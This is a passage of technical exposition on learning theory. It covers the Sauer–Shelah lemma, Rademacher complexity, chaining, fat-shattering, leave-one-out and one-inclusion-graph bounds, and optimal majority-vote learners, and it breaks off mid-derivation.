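The Sauer–Shelah lemma connects the VC dimension to the growth function. For a class of VC dimension d and m ≥ d ≥ 1,

τ(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d) ≤ (em/d)^d,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points from m. The number of labelings doubles with each new point until m = d, and after that it grows only polynomially.

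The proof establishes a stronger result, due to Pajor, that on any finite set a class shatters at least as many subsets as it produces labelings. The lemma follows because no shattered subset has more than d points. The proof is by induction on the number of labelings. A class with one labeling shatters the empty set, so the claim holds. If a class has more than one labeling, some point x receives both labels, and we split the class into the predictors that label x as 1 and those that label it 0. The two parts produce different labelings, so their counts add up to the total, and by induction each part shatters at least as many subsets as it has labelings. The full class shatters every subset that either part shatters. If both parts shatter the same subset T, then T does not contain x, and the full class also shatters T together with x, which neither part does. The full class therefore shatters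 at least as many subsets as the two parts combined, even when we count each shared subset twice.

Several people found this lemma independently. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved it for statistical learning, Sauer to answer a question of Erdős, and Shelah, with Perles, for a problem in logic. *Understanding Machine Learning* repeats Gil Kalai's story that Perles forgot his proof and later proved the lemma again when a colleague asked about it.

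For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the sample and ghost sample together contain 20,000 points. These points have about 10⁶⁰²⁰ possible labelings, of which the class produces at most 10³⁸. The resulting bound on E[G] is 0.132. Adding 0.015 gives a bound on G that holds with probability at least 99%.

In the realizable setting, a variant of the proof uses hardly any concentration. Suppose a predictor makes no errors on S but has risk above ε. If n ≥ 8/ε, it makes at least εn/2 errors on the ghost sample with probability at least one half, by Chebyshev's inequality. The probability that such a predictor exists is therefore at most twice the probability that some predictor makes no errors on S and at least εn/2 on S′. Now fix the pairs and swap each on a coin toss. A labeling with k errors among the 2n points passes only if every error lands in the ghost sample, which has probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. Adding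 up over the labelings gives

Pr[some predictor with no training errors has risk above ε] ≤ 2τ(2n) · 2^(−εn/2).

By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a sample size of order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε suffices. For thresholds at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this general formula requires 726 examples, while the direct argument with two critical regions needs 106.

### Rademacher complexity

The growth function describes the worst set of points, which may look nothing like the data. Sutherland (2025), in *Rademacher Complexity*, stops the proof one step earlier, before the counting. A bound on the learned predictor's risk needs only the one-sided gap, the supremum of R(h) − R̂(h). After symmetrization, the supremum of a difference is at most the sum of two suprema, one for each sample, and both have the same expectation. This gives

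E[ sup_{h∈H} (R(h) − R̂(h)) ] ≤ 2 E[Rad], where Rad = E_ρ[ sup_{h∈H} (1/n) Σᵢ ρᵢ ℓ(h, zᵢ) ].

Rad is the Rademacher complexity of the class on the sample, which measures how well the losses in the class can match random signs. A class with one predictor has complexity zero. If the losses could take every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample, the complexity would be 1.

For losses between 0 and 1, McDiarmid's inequality again supplies the confidence. Hoeffding's inequality takes care of the comparison with the best predictor in the class, which is fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, ERM's output satisfies

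R(ĥ) ≤ inf_{h∈H} R(h) + 2 E[Rad] + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n).

Counting vectors gives one bound on the complexity. By Massart's lemma, a finite set of N vectors whose entries have a root-mean-square value of at most r has Rademacher complexity at most r√(2 ln N/n). The lemma follows from the bound on the maximum of sub-Gaussian variables. Combined with the Sauer–Shelah lemma, it bounds the expected one-sided gap by √(2d ln(en/d)/n), which is 0.126 in the example above.

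Counting isn't always needed. Consider linear predictors w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ B on inputs with ‖x‖ ≤ C. For any signs, the largest value of w·Σρᵢxᵢ is B times the length of Σρᵢxᵢ. The cross terms in the squared length average to zero, because different signs are independent, so the expected squared length is Σ‖xᵢ‖², which is at most nC². The Rademacher complexity of the predictions is therefore at most BC/√n. A contraction lemma of Talagrand's transfers this bound to the logistic loss, because that loss never changes by more than the prediction does. Sutherland concludes that with probability at least 1 − δ, ERM has an excess risk of at most

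(BC/√n)(2 + √(2 ln(2/δ))).

The dimension of the inputs does not appear in the bound. Concentration is also no longer needed to bound the mean, which follows from a variance calculation, and only the confidence term relies on exponential moments.

### Chaining

For classes of VC dimension d, the bounds so far have the form √(d ln(n/d)/n), while the best possible rate is √(d/n). The extra logarithm arises because Massart's lemma counts two labelings as fully distinct even when they differ at a single point.

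A first remedy is to group similar predictors. On a given sample, each predictor's zero-one losses form a vector of n zeros and ones. Let the distance between two vectors be the square root of the fraction of positions where they differ. A cover at radius r is a finite set of representatives with every vector within r of at least one of them. Haussler proved in 1995 that a class of VC dimension d has a cover with at most (K/r²)^d members, where K is a constant, regardless of n. Applying Massart's lemma to the representatives and adding r for the approximation error gives a bound of about r + √(2d ln(K/r²)/n). However, making the first term as small as √(d/n) requires an r so small that the logarithm in the second term grows with n again.

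Dudley's chaining method uses covers at radii 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Let vᵢ be the representative of v at radius 2⁻ⁱ. Then v is the sum of the steps vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁, plus a small remainder. Finer covers have more members, but the steps between them are shorter. At level i, the logarithm of the number of possible steps is of order d(i + 1), and each step has length at most 3 · 2⁻ⁱ. The bound in Massart's lemma is proportional to the length and to the square root of this logarithm, so level i contributes at most a constant times 2⁻ⁱ√(d(i + 1)/n). The sum over all levels converges to a total of order √(d/n).

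Chaining still relies on concentration. It applies the exponential-moment bound at every level to differences between predictors, which have small variance, whereas the earlier proof applied it once to whole predictors. This reduces the sample size from order d ln(1/ε)/ε² to order d/ε².

In the realizable setting, the logarithm can be a real cost of ERM. Kontorovich and Larsen (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, study a bound that covers both settings. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class satisfies

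|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ c · ( √( R̂(h)(d ln(e/R̂(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n ) + (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n ),

where c is a constant. When the empirical risk is a fixed fraction such as 30%, the first term dominates and the rate is √(d/n). At zero empirical risk only the second term remains. They prove that this bound is the best possible, up to constants, for halfspaces with an offset in two or more dimensions. Halfspaces through the origin in the plane behave better. Every such predictor without training errors has risk at most ln(2/δ)/n, by an argument with two critical regions like the one for thresholds. For predictors of this kind that do make errors, Kontorovich and Larsen remove the logarithm as long as the guarantee covers only predictors with risks in a narrow range. Covering all levels of risk at once costs an extra ln ln n, and they show that this cost is unavoidable.

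### The fundamental theorem and its lower bound

For binary classification with the zero-one loss, the following statements are equivalent:

- H has finite VC dimension.
- H has uniform convergence.
- Every ERM learner succeeds in the agnostic setting.
- Some learner succeeds in the agnostic setting.
- Some learner succeeds in the realizable setting.

*Understanding Machine Learning* calls this result the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. It credits the link between VC dimension and uniform convergence to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, and the link to PAC learning to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth (1989). The arguments above show that each statement in the list implies the next. To complete the proof of equivalence, we need to show that a class of infinite VC dimension is not learnable even in the realizable setting.

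Suppose H shatters a set of 2n points. Let D be uniform on this set, and let the label of each point be a fair coin toss. Because H shatters the set, every labeling matches some predictor in H. A learner with n examples sees at most half of the points and mislabels each of the others with probability 1/2. Its average risk is therefore at least 1/4, so some fixed labeling also gives an average risk of at least 1/4. Since risk is at most 1, the risk for that labeling exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, the same bound as for the class of all labelings. A class of infinite VC dimension shatters sets of every size, so this argument, which uses only symmetry and averaging, shows that no number of examples is enough.

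Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, extends this argument to larger samples. The proof puts most of the probability on one of d shattered points and spreads the remaining (d − 1)/(4n) evenly over the others. With probability above 7%, the sample contains at most half of these rare points, and the previous argument applies to them. For n > d/2, every learner therefore has some realizable distribution on which its risk exceeds (d − 1)/(32n) with probability above 1/100. In the agnostic setting, the rare points get noisy labels that are only slightly biased towards 0 or 1, so the learner needs many examples to find the direction of each bias. The excess risk is then at least √(d/(320n)) with probability at least 1/64.

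Up to constant factors, the sample sizes that are necessary and sufficient are:

| Guarantee | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² |
| Agnostic learning | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² |
| Realizable learning by ERM | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε | (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε |

In agnostic binary classification, no alternative to uniform convergence can improve the worst-case sample size by more than a constant factor. Larger improvements are possible in the realizable setting and for distributions easier than the worst case. Outside binary classification, some convex problems are learnable without uniform convergence, so the equivalence between learnability and uniform convergence can fail.

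### Real-valued predictors and the fat-shattering dimension

A class of real-valued predictors can have uniform convergence even if, at any set of points, its functions can go above or below fixed levels in every pattern. This is possible because the variations may be too small to affect an average much. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ > 0 ignores variations smaller than γ. It is the largest number m for which there are points x₁, …, x_m and fixed levels r₁, …, r_m such that, for each of the 2^m ways to mark the points high or low, some f in the class has f(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ + γ/2 at every high point and f(xᵢ) ≤ rᵢ − γ/2 at every low point.

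For example, take all functions from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] with slope at most 1. Such a function can rise or fall by γ between two neighbouring points only if the points are at least γ apart. At γ = 0.1, eleven points fit, so the fat-shattering dimension is 11. The dimension rises towards infinity as γ shrinks but is finite at every scale. Work from the 1990s showed that, for bounded classes, being finite at every scale is equivalent to uniform convergence.

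Knowing the dimension at only one scale γ limits the accuracy. The class of all functions with values strictly between −γ/2 and γ/2 has dimension zero at that scale, because no function in it varies by as much as γ. But for any sample, the class contains a function that is close to −γ/2 at every sample point and close to γ/2 elsewhere. If D is uniform over an interval, this function's sample average differs from its expectation by almost γ, however large the sample. The natural target is therefore an error of γ + ε, where more examples reduce ε.

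Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, reached this target in October 2026 with the same sample size as in the binary case. For functions with values in [−1, 1] and fat-shattering dimension d at scale γ, every average in the class is within γ + ε of its expectation, with probability at least 1 − δ, once n is of order

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

They also construct, for every γ below 1 and every d, a class that needs this many examples. Earlier results had a larger error or a larger sample size. According to *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (2026), a 1997 theorem guaranteed uniform convergence only at an error of cγ with c at least 10. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* reduced the error to γ, but its sample size had extra logarithmic factors. Other work had the right sample size, but its error was a constant multiple of γ.

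The proof of Alon and colleagues has the same outline as the binary one. The class has covers at every radius above γ/2, and their size does not depend on n. Standard chaining would turn these covers into a bound on Rademacher complexity with a leading term of 4 · γ/2 = 2γ, and symmetrization would double this to 4γ. The bound is this loose because the radii stop shrinking at γ/2, so two successive representatives of the same vector may be a distance γ apart even at the finest levels.

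The remedy is to move the representatives. Suppose v lies within R of its old representative y and within r of its new one x, where r is slightly smaller than R. Then v lies in the overlap of two balls. By Euclidean geometry, a ball of radius r centered at a suitable point within √(R² − r²) of y contains this overlap. Replacing x by that center keeps the accuracy at r and makes the step from y short when R and r are close. With radii γ/2 + 4⁻ⁱ, the steps shrink like 2⁻ⁱ and their contributions again add up to order √(d/n). The complexity bound now starts at γ/2, which symmetrization doubles to γ.

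The proof uses concentration in the same places as for binary classes, with Massart's lemma at each level of the chain and McDiarmid's inequality at the end. The logarithm of the cover size in this proof grows like d ln³(1/ε) as the radius approaches γ/2 + ε. It is not known whether a single logarithm would be enough at that radius, but the answer would not affect the sample size, because chaining absorbs the logarithms.

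## Bounds from symmetry: the leave-one-out argument

The leave-one-out argument bounds a learner's expected risk without any concentration inequality. It uses only the learner's behavior on n + 1 examples when one of them is hidden, whereas uniform convergence controls every predictor the learner might output.

Draw n + 1 examples independently from D, train on the first n and test on the last. The average loss on the test example is the expected risk E[R(A(S))]. The n + 1 examples are exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution is the same in every order. Testing on the first example, or on any other, and training on the rest therefore gives the same average loss. Write T for the n + 1 examples and T₋ᵢ for T without zᵢ. Averaging over the choice of test example gives

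E[R(A(S))] = E[ (1/(n+1)) Σᵢ ℓ(A(T₋ᵢ), zᵢ) ].

The bracketed quantity on the right is the leave-one-out error of the learner on T. If it is small for every possible T, its expectation is also small, so the argument does not need a concentration inequality.

The threshold learner puts its threshold at the largest example labeled 1. If we hide one of n + 1 points and train on the rest, the learner errs on the hidden point only if that point is the largest of those labeled 1. At most one of the n + 1 choices leads to an error, so the expected risk is at most 1/(n + 1), the same bound we got earlier by integrating the tail probability.

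### The perceptron

The perceptron learns a linear classifier, which labels x as +1 or −1 by the sign of w·x. It starts with w = 0 and cycles through the examples in order until a whole pass produces no mistake. Whenever y(w·x) ≤ 0 on an example (x, y), it counts a mistake and replaces w by w + yx.

Suppose every input has length at most r, and some vector w* of length 1 satisfies y(w*·x) ≥ γ on every example. The number γ is the margin. Novikoff proved in 1962 that the perceptron then makes at most r²/γ² mistakes, however long it runs. Each mistake raises w*·w by at least γ, so after m mistakes w*·w is at least mγ. Each mistake also changes ‖w‖² by 2y(w·x) + ‖x‖². The first term is at most zero, because the rule updates only on mistakes, so the change is at most r² and ‖w‖ ≤ r√m. Since w* has length 1,

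mγ ≤ w*·w ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ r√m,

and therefore m ≤ r²/γ².

Bartlett and Rakhlin (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, turn this count into a bound on risk. Run the perceptron on all n + 1 examples until it stops making mistakes. An example that never caused a mistake never changed w. Without it, the perceptron would have made the same updates and reached the same final w, which labels that example correctly. Only examples that caused a mistake can be leave-one-out errors, and there are at most r²/γ² of them. Hence

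E[R] ≤ r²/(γ²(n + 1)).

With r/γ = 10 and n = 9,999, the expected error is at most 100/10,000 = 1%. This bound does not depend on the number of input dimensions, which may be infinite.

The Rademacher bound for linear predictors doesn't depend on the dimension either. For the classifier that separates the same training data with the largest margin, it gives an expected error of at most 2r/(γ√n), or 20%. The leave-one-out bound falls like 1/n because it comes from counting mistakes directly, without estimating an average. Bartlett and Rakhlin caution that a margin is a stronger assumption than the absence of label noise.

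### The one-inclusion graph

Many classes of finite VC dimension have no margin. In 1988 Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth found a learner with expected risk at most d/(n + 1) for every class of VC dimension d in the realizable setting. They list every situation the learner could face and choose all the predictions together.

For a fixed set of n + 1 points, the one-inclusion graph has a vertex for each labeling that H produces and an edge between any two labelings that differ at exactly one point. Suppose the label of one point is hidden. If only one labeling in the graph agrees with the visible labels, that labeling determines the hidden label. Otherwise two labelings agree with them, and the learner has to choose between these two, which amounts to directing the edge that joins them towards its choice. Directing every edge gives an orientation of the graph, which fixes the learner's prediction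 in every case.

If the true labeling is v, the learner errs on a hidden point exactly when the arrow on the corresponding edge points away from v. The number of leave-one-out errors is then the number of arrows leaving v, called its out-degree. A good learner orients the edges so that the largest out-degree is small.

Intervals on a line can label four distinct points in 11 of the 16 possible ways, and the graph of these labelings has 16 edges. If every edge points to the labeling with fewer 1s, the learner predicts 1 for the hidden point only when that point lies between two visible 1s.

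| True labeling | Labelings that differ at one point | Arrows leaving (errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 | 0 |
| 0100 | 0000, 1100, 0110 | 1 |
| 0110 | 0100, 0010, 1110, 0111 | 2 |
| 1110 | 0110, 1100, 1111 | 2 |
| 1111 | 0111, 1110 | 2 |

Each of the remaining six labelings behaves like one of these. The learner can err only at the two ends of the true interval, so it makes at most 2 errors, which equals the VC dimension of intervals. With all the arrows reversed, the learner would predict 1 wherever an interval allows it. If the true labeling is 0000, it errs on each of the four points when that point is hidden, even though each prediction comes from an interval with no training errors. ERM requires only consistency with the visible labels, and that alone does not guarantee a small leave-one-out error.

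A good orientation exists for every class, and the proof has two steps. The first shows that a set V of labelings with VC dimension d has at most d|V| edges. Remove one point x. Let V₁ be the set of labelings that remain on the other points, and let V₂ contain those that occurred with both labels at x. Then |V| = |V₁| + |V₂|. The VC dimension of V₂ is at most d − 1, because V shatters any set that V₂ shatters together with x. Now count the edges. Exactly |V₂| of them join labelings that differ at x. Every other edge becomes an edge of V₁ when we drop x, and two of them become the same edge only if that edge also lies in V₂. By induction on the number of points, the total is at most

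d|V₁| + (d − 1)|V₂| + |V₂| = d|V|.

The second step spreads the errors evenly. Each labeling gets d tokens, and each edge must be matched to its own token from one of its two ends. By Hall's marriage theorem, this is possible if every set of edges has at least as many tokens at its ends as it has edges. To check this condition, let U be the set of labelings at the ends of any set of edges. The VC dimension of U is at most d, so there are at most d|U| edges within U. Since U holds exactly d|U| tokens, the condition is met. If each edge then points away from the labeling that supplied its token, no labeling has more than d arrows leaving it. Dughmi (2025), in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, uses the same kind of matching to describe classification with any number of labels.

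To predict at a new point x, the learner adds x to its n training points, builds the graph for the n + 1 points and follows the arrow. It builds the same graph whichever of the n + 1 points is hidden, so the count of errors applies, and exchangeability gives

E[R] ≤ d/(n + 1).

The leading constant is also the best possible. The bound avoids the logarithmic factor that ERM can incur in the realizable setting, because the proof doesn't require all empirical risks to be accurate at once. But the computation can be impractical: for d = 10 and n = 10,000, the graph can have more than 10³³ vertices, and each new x needs its own graph. The learner is improper, because its predictions on different points need not together form a hypothesis in H.

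### A good average with a bad tail

Exchangeability controls only the average risk over training samples. Researchers have long asked whether a small leave-one-out error also means a small risk on nearly every sample. As Aden-Ali and colleagues recount, Lunts and Brailovsky gave an example in 1967 in which the leave-one-out error is small but the risk varies widely from sample to sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked in 1974 whether most practical algorithms avoid this problem. Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that every one-inclusion rule does, and that its risk is of order d/n + ln(1/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ.

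The learners that Aden-Ali and colleagues constructed refute the conjecture, because they are one-inclusion rules and their tail is no better than Markov's inequality guarantees. The simplest case uses the functions on the whole numbers that equal 1 at no more than one point, a class with VC dimension 1. The 2n equally likely points are the numbers from 1 to 2n, and every true label is again 0. We ignore repeated draws, which the full proof handles. On n + 1 points, the graph is a star, with the all-zero labeling at the center and an edge from it to each labeling with a single 1. One arrow may leave the center, so among any n + 1 points the rule may err at one.

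The construction chooses these permitted errors so that they fall on the same training samples. For a fixed remainder a, the rule wrongly predicts 1 at x whenever the other n numbers add up to a modulo 2n + 1. Among any n + 1 points at most one x qualifies, because two such points would differ by a multiple of 2n + 1. The rule is therefore a valid one-inclusion rule with expected risk at most 1/(n + 1). But if the training sample itself adds up to a, the rule errs at every number it has not seen, which is half of them. There are 2n + 1 possible remainders, so for some a at least one in 2n + 1 samples adds up to a. Such sets of numbers come from coding theory, where they are known as Varshamov–Tenengolts codes. If the errors were placed at random instead, at most a fraction 1/n of the samples would have a risk above order ln n/n.

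The high-probability bound depends on the orientation as well as the class. For intervals of whole numbers, the orientation that predicts with the smallest consistent interval has the optimal high-probability bound. Another orientation, with at most one more arrow leaving any labeling, has the tail given by Markov's inequality, although the expected bound does not distinguish the two.

### Averaging over prefixes

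Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*, repair the tail with a small change to the algorithm. Let f_t be the predictor that the learner produces from the first t examples. Their method trains on every prefix from t = n/4 to t = n − 1 and combines the resulting predictors. It makes two assumptions. The learner must ignore the order of its examples, and its leave-one-out errors on any realizable sample must add up to at most M. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average risk satisfies

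(4/(3n)) · Σₜ R(f_t) ≤ 4.82 · (M + ln(2/δ))/n.

The proof tests each f_t on training example t + 1, which f_t has not seen. Given the first t examples, the expected loss in this test is R(f_t). The total loss over all tests therefore differs from the sum of the risks R(f_t) by a sum of terms that each have mean zero given the earlier examples. The partial sums of these terms form a martingale, the same structure used in the proof of McDiarmid's inequality.

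It remains to show that the total loss is small, which again follows from exchangeability. We fix the set of n examples, put them in random order, and reveal the order from the end backwards. When we know which examples are the first t + 1 but not how they are arranged, each is equally likely to be in position t + 1. The expected loss in that test is therefore the leave-one-out error on those examples, which is at most M/(t + 1). Knowing the results of later tests does not change this, because f_t ignores the order of its training examples, so those results do not depend on how the first t + 1 are arranged. Summing M/(t + 1) from t = n/4 gives a total of at most about M ln 4, whereas starting from the first example would give about M ln n and reintroduce the logarithm. For a one-inclusion rule with d = 10 and n = 10,000, the expected total is at most about 14 mistakes in 7,500 tests.

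Both steps need a concentration inequality, and the one that serves is a Chernoff bound for martingales. Suppose the losses W₁, W₂, … lie between 0 and 1, and let pᵢ be the mean of Wᵢ given the past. The convexity argument from Hoeffding's lemma gives E[e^(λWᵢ) | past] ≤ e^((e^λ − 1)pᵢ) for λ > 0. Multiplying along the sequence and applying Markov's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

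Σ Wᵢ ≤ ((e^λ − 1)/λ) · Σ pᵢ + ln(1/δ)/λ.

A companion inequality bounds Σ pᵢ in terms of Σ Wᵢ in the same way. The confidence term is added to the number of mistakes, so ln(1/δ) is added to M in the final bound, whereas boosting on separate batches multiplies it by d, giving d ln(1/δ)/n.

For classification, the final predictor takes a majority vote. Wherever the vote is wrong, at least half of the predictors are wrong, so its risk is at most twice their average. With one-inclusion rules and M = d, this gives a risk of at most 9.64(d + ln(2/δ))/n, the optimal order. (Hanneke had reached that order in 2016 with a vote among ERM predictors.) For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the realizable bounds compare as follows:

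| Method | Bound at 99% confidence | Bound at 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence, any ERM learner | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| One-inclusion rule with Markov's inequality | 10% | vacuous |
| Majority vote over prefixes | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The one-inclusion rule's expected risk here is at most 0.1%. This bounds only the average over samples, so a guarantee for nearly every sample requires concentration again, but only for a single sequence of losses. The proof needs neither a union bound over predictors nor uniform convergence. In August 2026, *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy) extended the method to noisy labels, with a martingale inequality that also uses the variance.

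The approach helps most where uniform convergence is slow. Suppose the labels follow a nondecreasing function from [0, 1] to [0, 1], and the loss is the absolute error. The learner predicts the label of the nearest training point to the left of x, or 0 if there is none. If we hide each of n + 1 points in turn, the errors are the successive increases in the labels, so they add up to at most 1. The expected risk is therefore at most 1/(n + 1), and averaging the predictions over prefixes of the sample gives a bound of order ln(1/δ)/n with high probability. The uniform convergence bound that Aden-Ali and colleagues derive for ERM on this class is of order 1/√n.

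### Hidden labels and PAC learning

The leave-one-out error also defines a learning problem that involves no distribution. In this problem, called the transductive model, an adversary picks n labeled points, one label is hidden at random, and the learner predicts it from the point and the other n − 1 labeled examples. *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) defines the learner's error in the realizable case as its average over the hidden position, for the worst choice of points and labels. Dughmi compares the model with puzzles in which players guess the color of their own hat from everyone else's. In the agnostic version, the adversary may choose any labels, and we subtract the error of the best predictor in H on the same n points.

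In the realizable setting, the transductive and PAC models are equivalent up to constant factors in the error and a modest number of extra examples. Exchangeability and prefix averaging turn a transductive learner into a PAC learner. For the other direction, Dughmi describes training the PAC learner on n examples drawn with replacement from the n − 1 visible points. If the draws came from all n points, the expected loss on a random point would be at most ε + δ. Such draws miss the hidden point with probability about 1/e, or 37%, and when they do, they have the same distribution as draws from the visible points. Because the loss is never negative, its average over those cases is at most about e(ε + δ). Resampling also stops an ERM learner from singling out the hidden point, because it leaves out about 37% of the visible points as well.

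This argument fails in the agnostic setting, where the excess loss can be negative. A learner that memorizes noisy labels has lower loss than every predictor in H on its training points, and this negative excess loss can offset a large excess loss on the points it has not seen. The known general remedy uses a transductive sample larger by a factor of 1/ε.

Dughmi, Kalayci and York (2024), in *Is Transductive Learning Equivalent to PAC Learning?*, prove that for any loss between 0 and 1, a transductive learner with error ε/4 can still be converted into a PAC learner with excess risk ε, using about (8/ε²) ln(2/(εδ)) further examples. The PAC learner again trains on prefixes of the sample, then uses held-out data to choose among the resulting predictors.

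For binary classification, they also show that the transductive problem is no harder than the PAC problem, up to constants. In the learner's worst case, every label is a fair coin toss. The learner then errs half the time on average, while the best predictor in H, chosen with hindsight, does better by luck. Its expected advantage is half the Rademacher complexity of H (with predictions written as ±1), which is of order at most √(d/n). Dughmi and colleagues conjectured that the equivalence extends to most natural losses, especially for classification with many labels.

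Dewasurendra (2026), in *Two Dimensions Govern Agnostic Multiclass Transduction*, proved the multiclass case up to logarithmic factors, even with infinitely many labels, where ERM can fail on learnable classes. In both models the best excess error is of order

d_DS/n + √(d_N/n).

The Natarajan dimension d_N is the largest number of points for which one can choose two different labels per point so that H produces every combination. The DS dimension d_DS is the largest number of points for which H produces a finite, nonempty set of labelings where, for each labeling and each point, another labeling in the set differs from it only at that point. Both dimensions equal the VC dimension when there are only two labels.

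Dewasurendra's learner ignores about a quarter of the labels it can see. The hidden point is then a random member of a large block that the learner never used, so the learner's sensitivity to removing one particular example no longer matters. The analysis compares losses on used and unused blocks using Hoeffding's inequality for sampling without replacement and a union bound, so it relies on concentration even though the guarantee concerns only an average. It remains open whether a PAC learner always yields an equally good transductive learner for general bounded losses in the agnostic setting.

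## Majority votes and the optimal sample size

In the realizable setting, the vote over prefixes reaches the lower bound of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, while ERM can need an extra factor ln(1/ε) on d. For some classes, every proper learner needs this factor, as Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, recount in their survey of earlier work. The simplest improper learners that avoid it take a vote among ERM classifiers.

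### Where a single classifier loses the logarithm

On a set of 101 points, the class of 101 functions that each assign label 1 to exactly one point and 0 to the rest has VC dimension 1. Let a* be the point that the true function labels 1, and let D be uniform over the other 100 points, so every training label is 0. A proper learner must output one of the 101 functions, and any wrong choice mislabels one of the 100 points, for a risk of 1%.

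Suppose we want a risk below 1%. From the sample, the learner can infer only that a* is not among the points it has seen. If a* was chosen at random, every unseen point is equally likely to be a*, so the learner has to see almost all of the other 100. After 461 examples, about one of them is still unseen on average, and any proper learner picks the wrong function about 36% of the time. A union bound over the 100 points shows that 917 examples are enough to see them all with 99% confidence.

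An improper learner can answer 0 everywhere until it sees a 1. It fails only if a* has probability at least ε and the sample misses it, so ln(1/δ)/ε examples suffice under any distribution. At 1% error and 99% confidence, that is 461 examples. With k points instead of 101, a proper learner needs about k ln k examples to reach an error below 1/k, which is where the factor ln(1/ε) comes from. Combining d such groups of points gives a class of VC dimension d, for which a proper learner needs on the order of d ln(1/ε)/ε examples.

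If the class also contains the function that is 0 everywhere, a proper learner can do well by outputting it. ERM can still do poorly, because it may instead output any function whose single 1 lies on an unseen point.

### From Simon's vote to bagging

Classifiers trained on different examples often make different errors, so a majority vote can cancel them. In the example, suppose we split 462 training examples into three blocks of 154 and train one consistent classifier (a member of the class with no training errors) on each. The vote is wrong only if two classifiers pick the same wrong point. If each picks at random among the points its block missed, this happens about 3% of the time. If each picks the first missed point in some fixed order, it happens about 30% of the time, and a general theorem has to cover both rules.

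Simon showed in 2015 that a vote among 2K − 1 consistent classifiers reduces the extra factor from ln(1/ε) to a logarithm iterated K times. Hanneke removed the factor in 2016 with an algorithm that trains classifiers on many overlapping subsets of the data and takes their majority vote. It builds the subsets by repeatedly cutting the data into quarters, which gives 2,187 subsets for n = 10,000.

Larsen proved in 2023 that bagging is optimal too. Bagging, a heuristic Breiman introduced in 1996, trains each classifier on examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the original sample. The number of resamples it needs grows only logarithmically with n and 1/δ.

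In 2024 Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy studied the majority vote of three classifiers, each trained on a separate block. They proved that its expected error has the optimal order d/n, but their high-probability bound had an extra factor of order ln ln(min(n/d, 1/δ)), which they conjectured was unnecessary. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved the conjecture in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (June 2026).

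### Why three classifiers are enough

Let n = 3m, and let a fixed rule choose a consistent classifier for each block of m examples. Write E₁, E₂ and E₃ for the sets of objects that the three classifiers mislabel, and P(E) for the probability that a new object falls in E. Each error set avoids every object in its own training block, and the possible error sets form a class of VC dimension d. A wrong vote requires at least two wrong classifiers, so

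R(vote) ≤ P(E₁ ∩ E₂) + P(E₁ ∩ E₃) + P(E₂ ∩ E₃).

It remains to bound the overlap of two error sets that come from independent blocks.

**The average overlap.** Let p(x) be the probability, over the training block, that the error set contains x. The average risk of one classifier is E[p(x)]. The blocks are independent, so two error sets both contain x with probability p(x)², and their average overlap is E[p(x)²]. We therefore need to know how often p(x) is large. For every a between 0 and 1,

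Pr[ p(x) > a ] ≤ (160/(am)) · (d ln(e/a) + 1).

To prove this, let G be the set of objects with p(x) > a, and let β be its probability. On average the error set covers more than a fraction a of G, so with probability at least a/2 it covers more than a/2 of G. But the training block should contain about βm objects from G, and the error set avoids them all. The classical VC bound for the realizable setting makes this unlikely. For N independent draws from G, the probability that any set in the class avoids them and still covers more than a/2 of G is at most 2(26/a)^(2d) · e^(−aN/8). Averaging over N, which is a binomial variable, turns the last factor into e^(−aβm/16). Hence

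a/2 ≤ 2(26/a)^(2d) · e^(−aβm/16),

and solving for β gives the claim.

Integrating this tail bound gives the average overlap:

E[p(x)²] = ∫₀¹ 2a · Pr[p(x) > a] da ≤ (320/m) ∫₀¹ (d ln(e/a) + 1) da = 320(2d + 1)/m.

For a single classifier, the 1/a in the tail bound contributes powers of ln(m/d) to the integral. The vote squares the probabilities, which introduces a factor a that cancels the 1/a and removes the logarithm.

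**High moments.** To get a high-probability bound, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy control the q-th moment of the overlap Z. Z^q is the probability that q fresh objects all fall in the overlap so, as before, E[Z^q] = E[p(x₁, …, x_q)²], where p is now the probability that one error set contains all q objects.

They add the objects one at a time. The probability for k objects equals the probability for the first k − 1 times the conditional probability that the error set also contains x_k. The tail bound holds for this conditional probability too, with the 1 replaced by ln(e/p(x₁, …, x_{k−1})). Conditioning on an event of probability p makes any other event at most 1/p times as likely, and because the VC bound is exponential, this costs only a logarithm. The cost grows as the objects accumulate, and the following quantity keeps track of it:

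M_k = E[ p(x₁, …, x_k)² · (64(d + q) + ln(e/p(x₁, …, x_k)))^(q−k) ].

One more integration like the one above shows that M_k ≤ (960/m) · M_{k−1}. The last term, M_q, is E[Z^q]. The starting value M₀ is (64(d + q) + 1)^q, because an empty list of objects has p = 1. After q steps,

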